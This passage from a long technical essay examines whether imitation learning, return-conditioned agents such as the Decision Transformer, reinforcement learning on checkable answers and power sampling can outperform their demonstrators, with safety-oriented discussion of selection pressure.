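For denoising, each expert knew a random share of the facts. With 100 experts who each knew 20%, the model got over 80% right. On a typical fact, about 20 experts give the correct answer and the other 80 spread their answers over many false alternatives, so the correct answer is usually the most common. At a temperature of one, accuracy stayed close to 20%, as the proof predicts.

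For selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and had experts write more often about areas they knew. With enough experts, the model was nearly always right, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own areas.

Selection can work without a low temperature because some experts are more likely than others to answer a given question. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 30% on the other's. Each scores 60% on a test covering both subjects equally. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that samples normally scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. If they wrote mostly about the subject they didn't know, the model would do worse than either of them. So selection can overcome a common misconception, but only if the people who know better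 write enough about it.

Generalization was harder. Each test question required combining two facts that no single expert knew together, such as who someone's employer is and where that employer was born. A one-billion-parameter model learned the separate facts almost perfectly and was trained on 80,000 worked examples, each combining facts known to a single expert. It answered 34% of the new combinations correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names and relations tend to occur together. Rephrasing the facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%.

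Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate name before answering. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization into selection, since the model only has to recall two facts that somebody knew. This matters for research, where a useful idea may depend on combining results from two fields. A model that has read the work in both fields may still miss the connection unless it reasons step by step.

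The experiments show that imitation can produce correct statements that none of the demonstrators could have made. But they used small models and simple facts, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a frontier system would perform. The framework also leaves out what the paper calls skill discovery, which would go beyond recombining what the experts already know.

### What pooling does to the dilemma

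The dilemma's second premise, that mild requests can't produce work better than the best demonstrators', looks too pessimistic. Nobody had to request a rare success in these experiments. Nobody had to specify a score either, so the models had no proxy score to exploit, which removes one of the main reasons to fear a maximizer.

However, low-temperature sampling can move a model far from its base distribution. In the earlier task with 40 decisions, if the most likely option at each decision has a probability of 50%, a model that always takes it ends up 40 bits from the base distribution. This is exactly as far as with a filter that requires 40 successes, each with even odds. The first chess model's games lasted 38 moves on average, so if its most likely move typically had a probability of 50%, each game was about 38 bits from ordinary play.

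The two procedures use those bits differently. A filter keeps whatever passes its test, however rare, so a shortcut that people take once in a million times can come to dominate. A model sampled at zero temperature always takes the likeliest option, so it will almost never choose an action that rare, because a more common one is nearly always available. If the likeliest option has a probability of one half, always taking it doubles its probability and rules out every other option. So for harms caused by a single bizarre action, sampling at zero temperature is safer than sampling from the base distribution, although the total number of bits suggests the opposite.

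Always choosing the most likely action can worsen harms that people routinely cause. If 60% of engineers would skip a tedious safety check, the model skips it every time. Long runs of typical choices can also lead to very unusual situations, where the model has little human behavior to base its predictions on. In the experiment with Mixtral by Cohen and colleagues, a period of silence in a conversation was enough to make further silence the most likely continuation. The most likely steps also don't necessarily produce the most likely complete answer, which is why a related method called power sampling favors complete answers to which the model assigns high probability.

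Pooling knowledge also supports the plan of Hubinger and colleagues more than it supports their critics' fears. Abreu and colleagues compare the three effects to things human groups already do: voting, passing a question to the right specialist, and having specialists reason together. An ideal team could do all of these, so the resulting gains should mostly stay below max human, and a model that achieves them has no particular reason to predict an AI author.

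How much a model gains from averaging and combining people's work depends on the task. A chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky already has a wider range than any individual. But in Go, the network trained on expert moves was far weaker than the one trained by self-play, even though professionals make many individual mistakes that a vote could remove. Pooling can't correct what nearly everyone gets wrong, just as a vote among physicists in 1900 would have endorsed Newton's mechanics.

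### Rediscovering relativity

A direct way to test whether imitation can overcome shared ignorance is to train a model only on text from before some date and see whether it can make a later discovery. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test for artificial general intelligence. According to *DeepMind CEO*, a Korean news report, the system would learn only what people knew by 1911 and have to derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing more generally whether models can rediscover known breakthroughs.

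The early attempts have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, summarizes several that *Nature* had reported on. In one, independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it evidence that later led to quantum mechanics and relativity. The evidence included the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the elevator thought experiment that helped Einstein develop general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually produced plausible phrases from old physics books without connecting them.

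Even the partial success wasn't a clean test of imitation. Hla's model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes a version that had extra training on physics texts and then reinforcement learning on observations that contradict 19th-century physics. Someone who knew the later theories chose those observations, whereas Planck and Einstein had to decide for themselves which oddities deserved an explanation, and that was a large part of their work.

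The largest model of this kind as of April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, raise Hassabis's question but report no attempt at a scientific discovery. They ran an easier test of whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could write Python programs after seeing a few examples. With 100 tries per problem, the models solved a few. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

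That change suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, and Levine and colleagues found that performance on the test improved slowly with model size. But we can learn little about imitation in general from the failures, because models this small can't do original physics when trained on modern text either. Talkie also did worse on standard tests than an identical model trained on the modern web, and removing questions that someone in 1930 couldn't have answered closed only about half of the gap. The developers partly blame errors in scanning old documents.

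Another difficulty is keeping later knowledge out of the training data. When asked about 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president and listed some of his New Deal laws, which it should not have known about. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this by asking models about 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model correctly recalls an event from after its cutoff, later text has probably leaked into its training data. A model could then easily seem to discover something it only remembers. For relativity, a single textbook left in the data by mistake might be enough.

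*InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents using ordinary models on tasks drawn from 30 scientific papers, and all but one of the models did worse on papers published after their training data ended. Some of the cutoff dates are estimates, and the newer papers may be harder. Later systems produced mathematical results in September and October 2026 that were absent from their training data, but those systems probably had extensive reinforcement learning.

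### Whether a predictor can make the leap

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models lack abduction, the ability to invent a hypothesis that would explain a puzzling fact, and that more data and computing power won't supply it. Models are good at induction, finding general patterns in many examples, and increasingly good at deduction, deriving consequences from premises. Zahavy argues that general relativity came from neither. There were too few observations to infer the theory from statistically, and Einstein couldn't deduce its axioms because they were the starting point, so he needed abduction. A current model given Einstein's assumptions might well derive the rest, but Zahavy thinks it could not have come up with them.

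张's article also describes an experiment that illustrates the problem, in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model the orbits of many simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. The model in effect used a different and incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system instead of finding a single law.

But the argument is weaker for a model that predicts people. Human writing contains many leaps to new hypotheses, most of them wrong, and a model that learned how people make these leaps could make new ones. It could learn this from other fields even if data about gravity were scarce. In May 2026, AI generated a disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. The disproof mostly combined ideas already in the literature, but Mullainathan also regards it as real conceptual progress because it introduced some small new abstractions.

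*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate how often a model will say something both new and true. In the paper's theory, if statements that appear exactly once make up 20% of the training data, then roughly 20% of further data would be statements not yet seen. A model whose probabilities match the world's should therefore give unseen statements about 20% of its probability. All of the model's discoveries come from that share, along with most of its falsehoods.

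Some unseen statements are plausible enough to be worth considering. Suppose that each of these has between a 10% and a 50% chance of being true. At most half of the model's 20% can then be discoveries, or 10% of everything it writes. If half of the 20% goes to implausible statements instead, at least a tenth of the remainder should be discoveries, or 1% of the total. For each discovery, the model will also produce between one and nine plausible falsehoods. (These figures leave out corrections for limited data and for errors in the model's probabilities.)

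To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and DNA changes with specified effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more one-off facts consistently led to more discoveries. This held in two families of models, and differences in the overall diversity of the data did not explain it. The discoveries are much smaller steps than relativity, but they are new results that the models produced by imitating existing ones.

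This kind of discovery conflicts with voting. Taking the most likely answer removes scattered errors, but it usually also removes correct ideas that few people would have had. To keep such ideas, a user has to sample widely and test the results to find the good ones. The test applies about 3.3 bits of selection pressure if one plausible new idea in ten is true, and about 20 bits if one in a million is. Discovery by sampling therefore brings back the risk, which voting avoided, of selecting ideas that pass only because the test is flawed. That risk is much higher when a reviewer judges a new physical theory than when a program checks a proof, because the program has few flaws to exploit.

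## What conditioning on a high score achieves in games and control tasks

Video games and simulated robots have exact scores, so they test conditioning more cleanly than scientific discovery does. Researchers can train a model on a record of mediocre play, ask it for a high score, and see what score it gets. Return-conditioned agents are built to take a target return, which is the total reward from an attempt. They learn from a fixed record of earlier attempts, usually by other programs, and make no attempts of their own during training.

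### Training and commanding a Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known agent of this kind. Each recorded attempt becomes a sequence that a language-model architecture can learn to continue. For each moment, the sequence lists the reward still to come, what the player observed, and what the player did. If an attempt earned 2 points, then 0, then 3, the rewards still to come were 5, 3 and 3. The network learns to predict the recorded action from a short stretch of this sequence. Because the reward still to come appears before each action, the network can learn how players act when they go on to earn a lot and when they go on to earn a little.

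A user gives the trained agent a target score, such as 5. The network picks an action, the game gives a reward, and the program subtracts that reward from the target. If the first action earns 2 points, the target becomes 3, and the process repeats until the game ends.

With unlimited data, the agent's choices follow the same calculation as the chess moves conditioned on a win, except that the condition is a score. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the resulting policy as the recorded behavior reweighted by return.

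Even mild conditioning can greatly improve performance. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in one room, pass through a second, and reach a door in a third. Random moves succeeded about 3% of the time, so conditioning on success applied only about 5 bits of selection pressure. After training on 10,000 random attempts, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time when conditioned on success. Plain imitation of the successful attempts did equally well. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), then a leading reinforcement learning method for fixed datasets, succeeded 13.3% of the time.

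CQL learns a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow each action. It did badly here because the reward came long after the agent picked up the key. On more ordinary tasks, the two methods were closer. The Decision Transformer roughly matched or beat CQL in three of four Atari games. In the fourth, Qbert, it reached 15% of a professional gamer's score, while CQL reached 104%. On nine datasets from simulated walking and running robots, it averaged 75 on a scale where an expert program scores 100, compared with 64 for CQL and 46 for imitating the whole record.

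Much of this gain came from selecting the better attempts. On a slightly different set of eight robot datasets, imitating only the top 10% of attempts worked as well as the Decision Transformer. This method did much worse on the smaller Atari dataset, where the top 10% was too little data. In Breakout, it reached 28.5% of the gamer's score, while the Decision Transformer, which also learned from the poor attempts, reached 267.5%.

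Chen and colleagues also set targets of about five times the best recorded return in Qbert and Seaquest. In Qbert, the agent did slightly worse than plain imitation. In Seaquest, they found that it could follow requests above the best recorded return, and concluded that it can sometimes extrapolate. But its average score in Seaquest was only 2.5% of the professional's, so the record it had to surpass was very weak.

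### One model for 41 games

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) scaled the method up by training one model with 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games. The training data was 4.1 billion moments of play by reinforcement learning programs, recorded as they progressed from beginner to expert.

A good target in one game may be unreasonable in another, so Lee and colleagues had the model choose its own. At each moment, the model predicts how likely each future return is, on a scale from −20 to 100. The program multiplies these probabilities by a factor that grows about 2.7 times for every 12 points, draws a target, and has the model choose an action to match. Penalized reinforcement learning would ideally produce the same exponential weighting, which here is applied to the target. The weighting favors the highest return over the lowest by a factor of about 22,000,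 so a return remains an unlikely target if the model gives it a probability far below 1 in 22,000. Drawing 128 possible targets and keeping the highest worked about as well.

The model reached 126% of human-level performance, compared with 101% for its training data, and beat plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games. Lee and colleagues also compared its three best attempts at each game with the best score in the data and found significant improvements in some games.

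That is direct evidence that conditioning can beat the best demonstrator, at least when the demonstrators are programs with much room to improve. Part of the advantage may come from taking the model's best attempts instead of its typical ones. Programs trained for a single game still did better overall than the model that played all the games.

### High scores that came from luck

Suppose a player can take a sure 5 points or a one-in-ten chance of 10. Everyone in the record who got 10 took the gamble, so an agent conditioned on a score of 10 always gambles, however often people chose the sure 5. It averages 1 point. An agent that maximized its average score would take the 5.

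More data doesn't help, because the agent already correctly predicts what players did before they scored 10. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated the problem with a game that offers a sure 1 point and two gambles. One gamble pays 1 point half the time but loses 2.5 points on average. If the recorded players choose at random, a third of those who score 1 have taken this gamble, so an agent that imitates those players averages −0.17 points. In the paper's tests, the Decision Transformer scored about zero even with the best choice of target. When it was trained on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, increasing the data from 5% to all 5 million frames made no difference.

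In the first example, someone who knew the odds could ask for 5 and get the sensible choice, but sometimes no target works. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the only possible scores are 0 and 1. Suppose the good action succeeds 99% of the time but players choose it only 1% of the time, while the bad action succeeds 1% of the time and players choose it 99% of the time. Both actions then produce the same number of successes, so an agent asked for a success picks each half the time and succeeds in only 50% of its attempts. Conditioning has made the good action 50 times as likely, but the agent's closeness to past behavior, which is the main safety argument for conditioning, prevents further improvement.

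Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, relabels the record before training. It first groups attempts by how the player acted, in a way meant to exclude the effects of chance. To do this, it trains a second network to predict what the game will do next, and adjusts the groups until knowing an attempt's group no longer improves that network's predictions. It then replaces each attempt's return with the average for its group. In the first example, every gamble gets the label 1, including those that returned 10, and the safe choice keeps the label 5. A request for 5 now gives the right behavior, and no attempt has the label 10.

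*You Can't Count on Luck* proves that, with ideal training, an agent conditioned on a goal can reliably reach it if and only if knowing that past players reached it reveals nothing extra about how the game responded to their actions. The paper's method, ESPER, groups past games by features that don't depend on luck and conditions on each group's average score. It scored a perfect 1 in the gambling game. In 2048, where winning earns 1 point, it averaged 0.81, compared with 0.57 for the Decision Transformer and 0.70 for CQL. But ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the grouping. Earlier tests missed the problem of lucky scores because benchmarks such as Atari are nearly deterministic. Conversations and driving in traffic are much less predictable.

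### Joining halves of different attempts

Suppose some recorded journeys start at A and pass through B but then fail to reach the goal, while others start at B and reach it. No recorded journey goes from A to the goal. A method that learns values can still find the route through B, because it works backward from the goal. It gives the goal a value of 1, then gives B a value of 1 because a journey reached the goal from there, and gives the move from A to B a value of 1 because it leads to B. Researchers call combining parts of different journeys "stitching".

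A return-conditioned agent at A has no successful journey to imitate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that this can happen even with unlimited data, because the agent learns from the total return of whole attempts. Similarly, the small language model often failed to combine two facts it had learned from different experts.

They also tested stitching with a simulated point that had to move around a wall to a goal. When the usual route from the start led toward the useful junction, a simple return-conditioned network did almost as well as the value-learning methods. It followed that route to the junction, then took the successful half of another. When the researchers added recorded attempts that went the other way, the network failed, and one of the value-learning methods partly failed. The Decision Transformer had already failed the easier version. It chooses actions based on its recent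 history, and no recorded history contained both halves.

Chen and colleagues had found some stitching in a simpler task. Their model learned from 1,000 random walks on a network of 20 points and came close to finding the shortest paths. About 16% of its paths joined pieces of different walks. That version predicted a new target at every point instead of only subtracting rewards from the first target, which may have helped it switch to a better route when one became available.

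The weakness is severe in larger mazes. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) lists results for a simulated four-legged robot. In a small maze, the Decision Transformer scores 66 and IQL, a value-learning method, scores 88. In one version of a medium-sized maze, the Decision Transformer scores 4 and IQL scores 71.

### Scores that the record lacks

A very high score may be too rare to appear in the record, even when the game involves no luck and one player could have made every move correctly. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example, roughly, a player chooses one of two machines and then plays up to 20 rounds, and a wrong move ends the game. The first machine gives 1 point per correct move, but recorded players find the correct move only 10% of the time. The second gives half a point, and they find it 50% of the time.

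The first machine is better for anyone who knows the correct moves. But players reach 5 points on it once in 100,000 games, compared with about once in 1,000 on the second machine. Conditioning on at least 5 points therefore favors the second machine, the worse one, by a factor of about 98. Conditioning rules out the second machine only when the target is more than 10 points, which that machine can't award. If players pick a machine at random, one game in 200 billion earns 11 points or more.

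A value-learning method needs far less data, because it can learn each move's reward, and whether the game continues afterward, from a few examples of that move. The return-conditioned agent needs to see almost the whole successful sequence, or low-scoring play similar enough to high-scoring play that it can infer what a high-scoring player would do. Sam Marks's scheme of repeated conditioning reduces this need by adding the agent's own best attempts to the data.

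Details of the scoring can affect how often high returns appear in the record. In another test by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a randomly moving point scored +1 for each moment in a central region and −1 for each moment in a ring around it. Most paths that reached the center spent longer in the ring than in the center, so few if any earned a positive total, and return-conditioned agents never learned to earn one. When the researchers replaced the ring with a reward that rose gradually toward the center, the same agents did well.

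### Conditions for success

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning works under three conditions. From every starting point, recorded players must reach exactly the requested return with probability at least α. At each step, the game must behave unpredictably with probability at most ε. And the target must fall by each reward the agent earns, as it does in the Decision Transformer. If the task lasts H steps and each pays at most 1 point, an agent with unlimited data falls short of the requested return by at most

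ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

on average. Take a task of 10 steps in which something unpredictable happens at one step in 100,000. If 1% of recorded attempts reach the target, the agent falls short by at most about 0.1 points. If only one attempt in 100,000 does, the limit is 100 points, which says nothing about a task with a maximum score of 10. The 1/α here is the 1/*p* of the safety limit, so a rarer request also gives luck more room to mislead the agent.

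In a fully predictable task, the shortfall is zero. If recorded players ever reach the best possible score, even extremely rarely, an agent trained on unlimited data will always reach it when conditioned on that score. This supports the dilemma's fourth premise in principle, since hard enough conditioning takes the agent from poor play to perfect play. The agent then scores as well as a maximizer and differs only in how often it uses each of the equally good strategies.

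Real records are finite, and the proven error bounds for learning from them are much less encouraging. One term in the bound is proportional to 1/α and shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of data, so keeping that term constant for a target that is ten times rarer would require 10,000 times as much data. The true requirement may be lower, but in long tasks α can shrink exponentially with the number of steps, as it does in the two-machine example.

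### Whether agents deliver the requested score

Recent work has measured how closely an agent's score follows the score requested. Yang and Zhang asked several agents for scores across the whole range in three simulated robot tasks. The Decision Transformer typically missed the target by 21 points, on a scale where an expert scores 100. In HalfCheetah, a running task, many agents behaved almost the same whatever the target.

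Chen and colleagues had reported nearly perfect agreement between target and achieved scores in HalfCheetah, but their targets reached only about half the expert's score. Most of their training data fell in that range, so the disagreement may be another result of poor coverage.

*Double Check My Desired Return* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent called Doctor, which generates candidate actions for a range of targets near the requested return. It uses a value function to estimate the return that would follow each action, then takes the one with the estimate closest to the request. On three robot tasks, this value-function check reduced the average error from about 23 points to 13. When the researchers removed the best attempts from the record, Doctor still came fairly close to targets somewhat above anything that remained. It was less accurate for low targets in a maze task,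 where requests for 10, 40 and 80 points produced 38, 47 and 80.

In a medical simulation, Doctor learned from a record of cautious treatment. When the target was 40% of the best recorded return, the agent's returns were 22% higher than those of plain imitation, with 52% fewer adverse events. When the target was 80%, returns were 65% higher, with 40% fewer adverse events. Doubling the target therefore raised returns by about a third, but it also raised adverse events by about a quarter, losing part of the safety gain over imitation.

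Yang and Zhang's own agent, Q-ALIGN DT, uses a value function during training. The training procedure raises or lowers the target score by a random amount and measures how the estimated value of the chosen action changes. If a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimated value, the procedure corrects the network. It also trains the value function on the actions the network would take if given a target above the recorded attempt's score. The resulting agent typically missed its target by 9 points.

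QT and QCS, two earlier agents that used value functions more directly, scored higher than the Decision Transformer but missed their targets by even more, 34 and 33 points. According to Yang and Zhang, such methods push toward the most valuable action whatever the user requests. This would be a serious defect in a safety design, because someone who asked for moderate performance might get close to the maximum.

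### What the value function adds

The robot tasks come with records of different kinds, which help separate the effect of conditioning from that of the value function. The table averages the results of Chen and colleagues for the first two methods, and of Yang and Zhang for the third, over the same three robots:

| Recorded play | Imitation | Decision Transformer | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent of medium skill | 61 | 61 | 87 |
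| An agent's whole progress up to medium skill | 23 | 62 | 87 |
| Equal parts medium agent and expert | 59 | 101 | 111 |

Conditioning on a high return adds nothing when all the play comes from one agent, but when the record mixes good and bad play, it raises the score to about the level of the best agent in the mixture. Q-ALIGN DT scores well above that level in the first two rows and somewhat above it in the third. Its network differs slightly from the Decision Transformer's, but Yang and Zhang found that this difference had little effect on peak scores. On these tasks, the original form of the dilemma's second premise looks about right for conditioning alone, and most of the further gain seems to come from learning values.

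That makes it doubtful that the repaired agents are still examples of conditioning. ESPER is one in a broad sense, because it changes the label on each attempt but the agent still imitates recorded players with a given label. Doctor and Q-ALIGN DT learn their value functions by reinforcement learning and use them to choose actions or to change which actions the network produces. Like AlphaStar, they combine imitation with reinforcement learning.

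In theory, a high enough target makes both Q-ALIGN DT and Doctor maximize their value functions. Yang and Zhang prove that an idealized Q-ALIGN DT takes the action with the highest estimated value as the target grows without limit, provided every action has some chance of appearing in the record. Pei and colleagues make a similar argument for Doctor. If the target is higher than anything achievable, the action whose estimated value is closest to the target is also the one with the highest estimate.

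Plain conditioning can also produce perfect play, but only where the record contains complete successes, and the 1/*p* limit still applies. An agent with a value function doesn't need complete successes, because it can build a strategy from steps that no one ever took together. This makes the agent stronger, but it also means that the rarity of the whole strategy no longer limits how likely the agent is to follow it. An agent that can join two halves of a maze route might also join individually harmless steps into a harmful plan that no recorded player carried out.

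Errors in the value function are another risk. Chen and colleagues suggested that the Decision Transformer did not need the usual safeguards of offline reinforcement learning because it did not optimize a learned function whose errors it could exploit. The newer agents lose part of that advantage and need safeguards. Doctor learns values only for actions that appear in the record. Q-ALIGN DT still imitates recorded actions and uses the value function mainly to decide which of two actions is better, without relying on the exact estimates.

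Doctor also limits the risk at each decision, because the agent chooses from a limited number of candidate actions. Suppose each candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of being some disastrous action, and the value function wrongly ranks that action first. With 300 candidates, the most that Pei and colleagues tested, the agent takes that action with probability at most 0.03%. Over 1,000 decisions, the probability could reach about 26%.

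## Whether reinforcement learning adds what sampling from the base model cannot

Researchers can compare conditioning with reinforcement learning directly in a language model. They can sample the base model hundreds of times, keep the correct answers, and check whether the same model solves any other problems after reinforcement learning. If it doesn't, the training has only made good answers easier to get.

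### Scoring answers by computer

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses problems that a program can grade. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and gets a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known one or its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a common method, compares several attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes attempts with positive results more likely. If one attempt in eight is right, its result is about +2.6 and the others' are about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

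Models before and after reinforcement learning are usually compared by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of success within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that is right 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. A trained model that is right half the time scores 50 times higher on one attempt but only slightly higher on 256. A high pass@k means that a user with a perfect checker could get the answer by rejection sampling, using up to *k* attempts.

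Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models led on one attempt, but the models they started from caught up, and usually overtook them, within tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on 2,000 contest problems and tested it on 821 others:

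| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on one attempt but slowly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. But three of the five other training algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried matched or slightly exceeded the base model on 256 attempts. All five finished between 67.0% and 69.7%.

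The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school contest with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern for recalling facts. The trained models led clearly up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed substantially by 256.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's catching up. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the base model could guess without reasoning, and read its answers to the hardest problems it solved. Excluding one ambiguous case, five of six problems had at least one sound derivation. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing a full set of tests by guessing is very hard.

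The comparison can detect new abilities when training adds them. A model trained to imitate the worked solutions of a stronger model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning achieves less with language models than in Go because there are so many possible texts. Random exploration would almost never earn a reward, so training has to start from a model that already writes sensibly, and that model then determines which solutions come up during training.

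### Whether longer training reaches new problems

The best-known counterclaim comes from ProRL (short for "prolonged reinforcement learning"), a 2025 project. According to Tomihari and Sato's summary in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), ProRL showed that a model trained for long enough can outperform its starting model even when both get many attempts.

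*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, tested the claim more stringently by giving the models up to 16,384 attempts per question. Of the 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL's model and its starting model both solved 2,388. Only the trained model solved another 48, and only the starting model solved another 175, so training lost more than three times as many problems as it gained.

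The results varied greatly by task. On a hard graph-coloring puzzle, training raised accuracy on one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model solved 28% of problems on one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30%, compared with 40%. On three other puzzles, ProRL's first version still scored higher than the starting model at the largest number of attempts tried. The starting model might have caught up with more attempts, since a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024.

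Some apparent gains come from how researchers run the test. Every test limits answer length, and an unfinished answer scores zero. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models, including ProRL's, with their starting models and divided each change in accuracy into three parts. The first came from finishing within the limit more often, and the second from being right more often after finishing. The third came from problems the trained model solved after the starting model had finished eight attempts and got them all wrong, minus the reverse cases.

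The third part never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang resampled or read the answers to 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and about five of these wins (3.5%) held up. The result is more convincing because counting a problem as new after only eight failures is a generous standard. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, ProRL's entire gain on physics came from finishing within the limit.

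The prompt can also skew the comparison, because the starting model may have a reasoning mode that the test doesn't turn on but that training teaches it to use. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) used the same reasoning format for both models. Training still raised accuracy with one attempt by 7.2 points, but with 256 attempts the two models were within 0.4 points of each other.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning does add something is *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The gap was narrowing, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, but the starting model still solved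 fewer problems in 256 attempts than the trained model did in eight.

*KARL* (2026) also argues that training teaches new abilities to agents that search for information. Its trained agent did better with two attempts than the starting model did with 16. However, 16 attempts is too few to tell whether training added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable, since the starting models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up.

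Most of these models are small, but Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a base model with a trillion parameters. They tracked the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts, which rose early in training and then leveled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. They interpret this as a phase of discovery followed by a longer phase of sharpening. They still call the base model's knowledge a "rigid upper bound", although their experiment shows only that one training run stopped widening the range of problems solved.

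Together, the experiments suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable answers mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve. It sometimes lets them solve new problems, especially early in training or on unfamiliar kinds of task, but these gains are usually small and may come with losses elsewhere.

### Power sampling

If training mostly favors answers the base model already considers likely, a better way of sampling might do the same job. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing answers from the power distribution:

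P_α(x) = P₀(x)^α / Σ P₀(x′)^α

Here P₀(*x*) is the base model's probability of the whole answer *x*, and the sum runs over all possible answers *x′*. Karan and Du set α to 4, so an answer that was ten times as likely as another becomes 10,000 times as likely. The method uses only the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to check or score the answers.

Power sampling differs from low-temperature sampling, which sharpens each word's probabilities separately. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 40% of the time and then always finishes the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts with B and then picks one of two endings with equal probability. The full answer that starts with A has a probability of 40%, and the two that start with B have 30% each. With α = 4, power sampling starts with A 61% of the time. Sampling at the equivalent low temperature starts with A only 16% of the time,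 because it favors B as the likelier first word without accounting for what follows. Karan and Du argue that accounting for later words helps with reasoning, where an attractive early step can lead to a weak solution.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random earlier position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the two versions' probabilities to decide whether to keep the new one. It does this ten times before starting the next block. Generating a typical answer this way takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

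For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Karan and Du report these accuracies on one attempt:

| Method | Contest mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

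Power sampling came close to the performance of reinforcement learning without any training, and with many attempts it solved as many problems as the base model. But sampling at a low temperature alone produced about three quarters of power sampling's gain in mathematics. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, so power sampling's better results in programming are less impressive than they look.

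Tomihari and Sato prove that the power distribution is also the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reward is the model's own log-probability for the answer. They show that the gain in real quality then depends on whether the answers to which the model assigns higher probability are also better. Power sampling can make a model more consistent in what it tends to get right, but like voting, it also reinforces the model's common mistakes.

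### Two tests from October 2026

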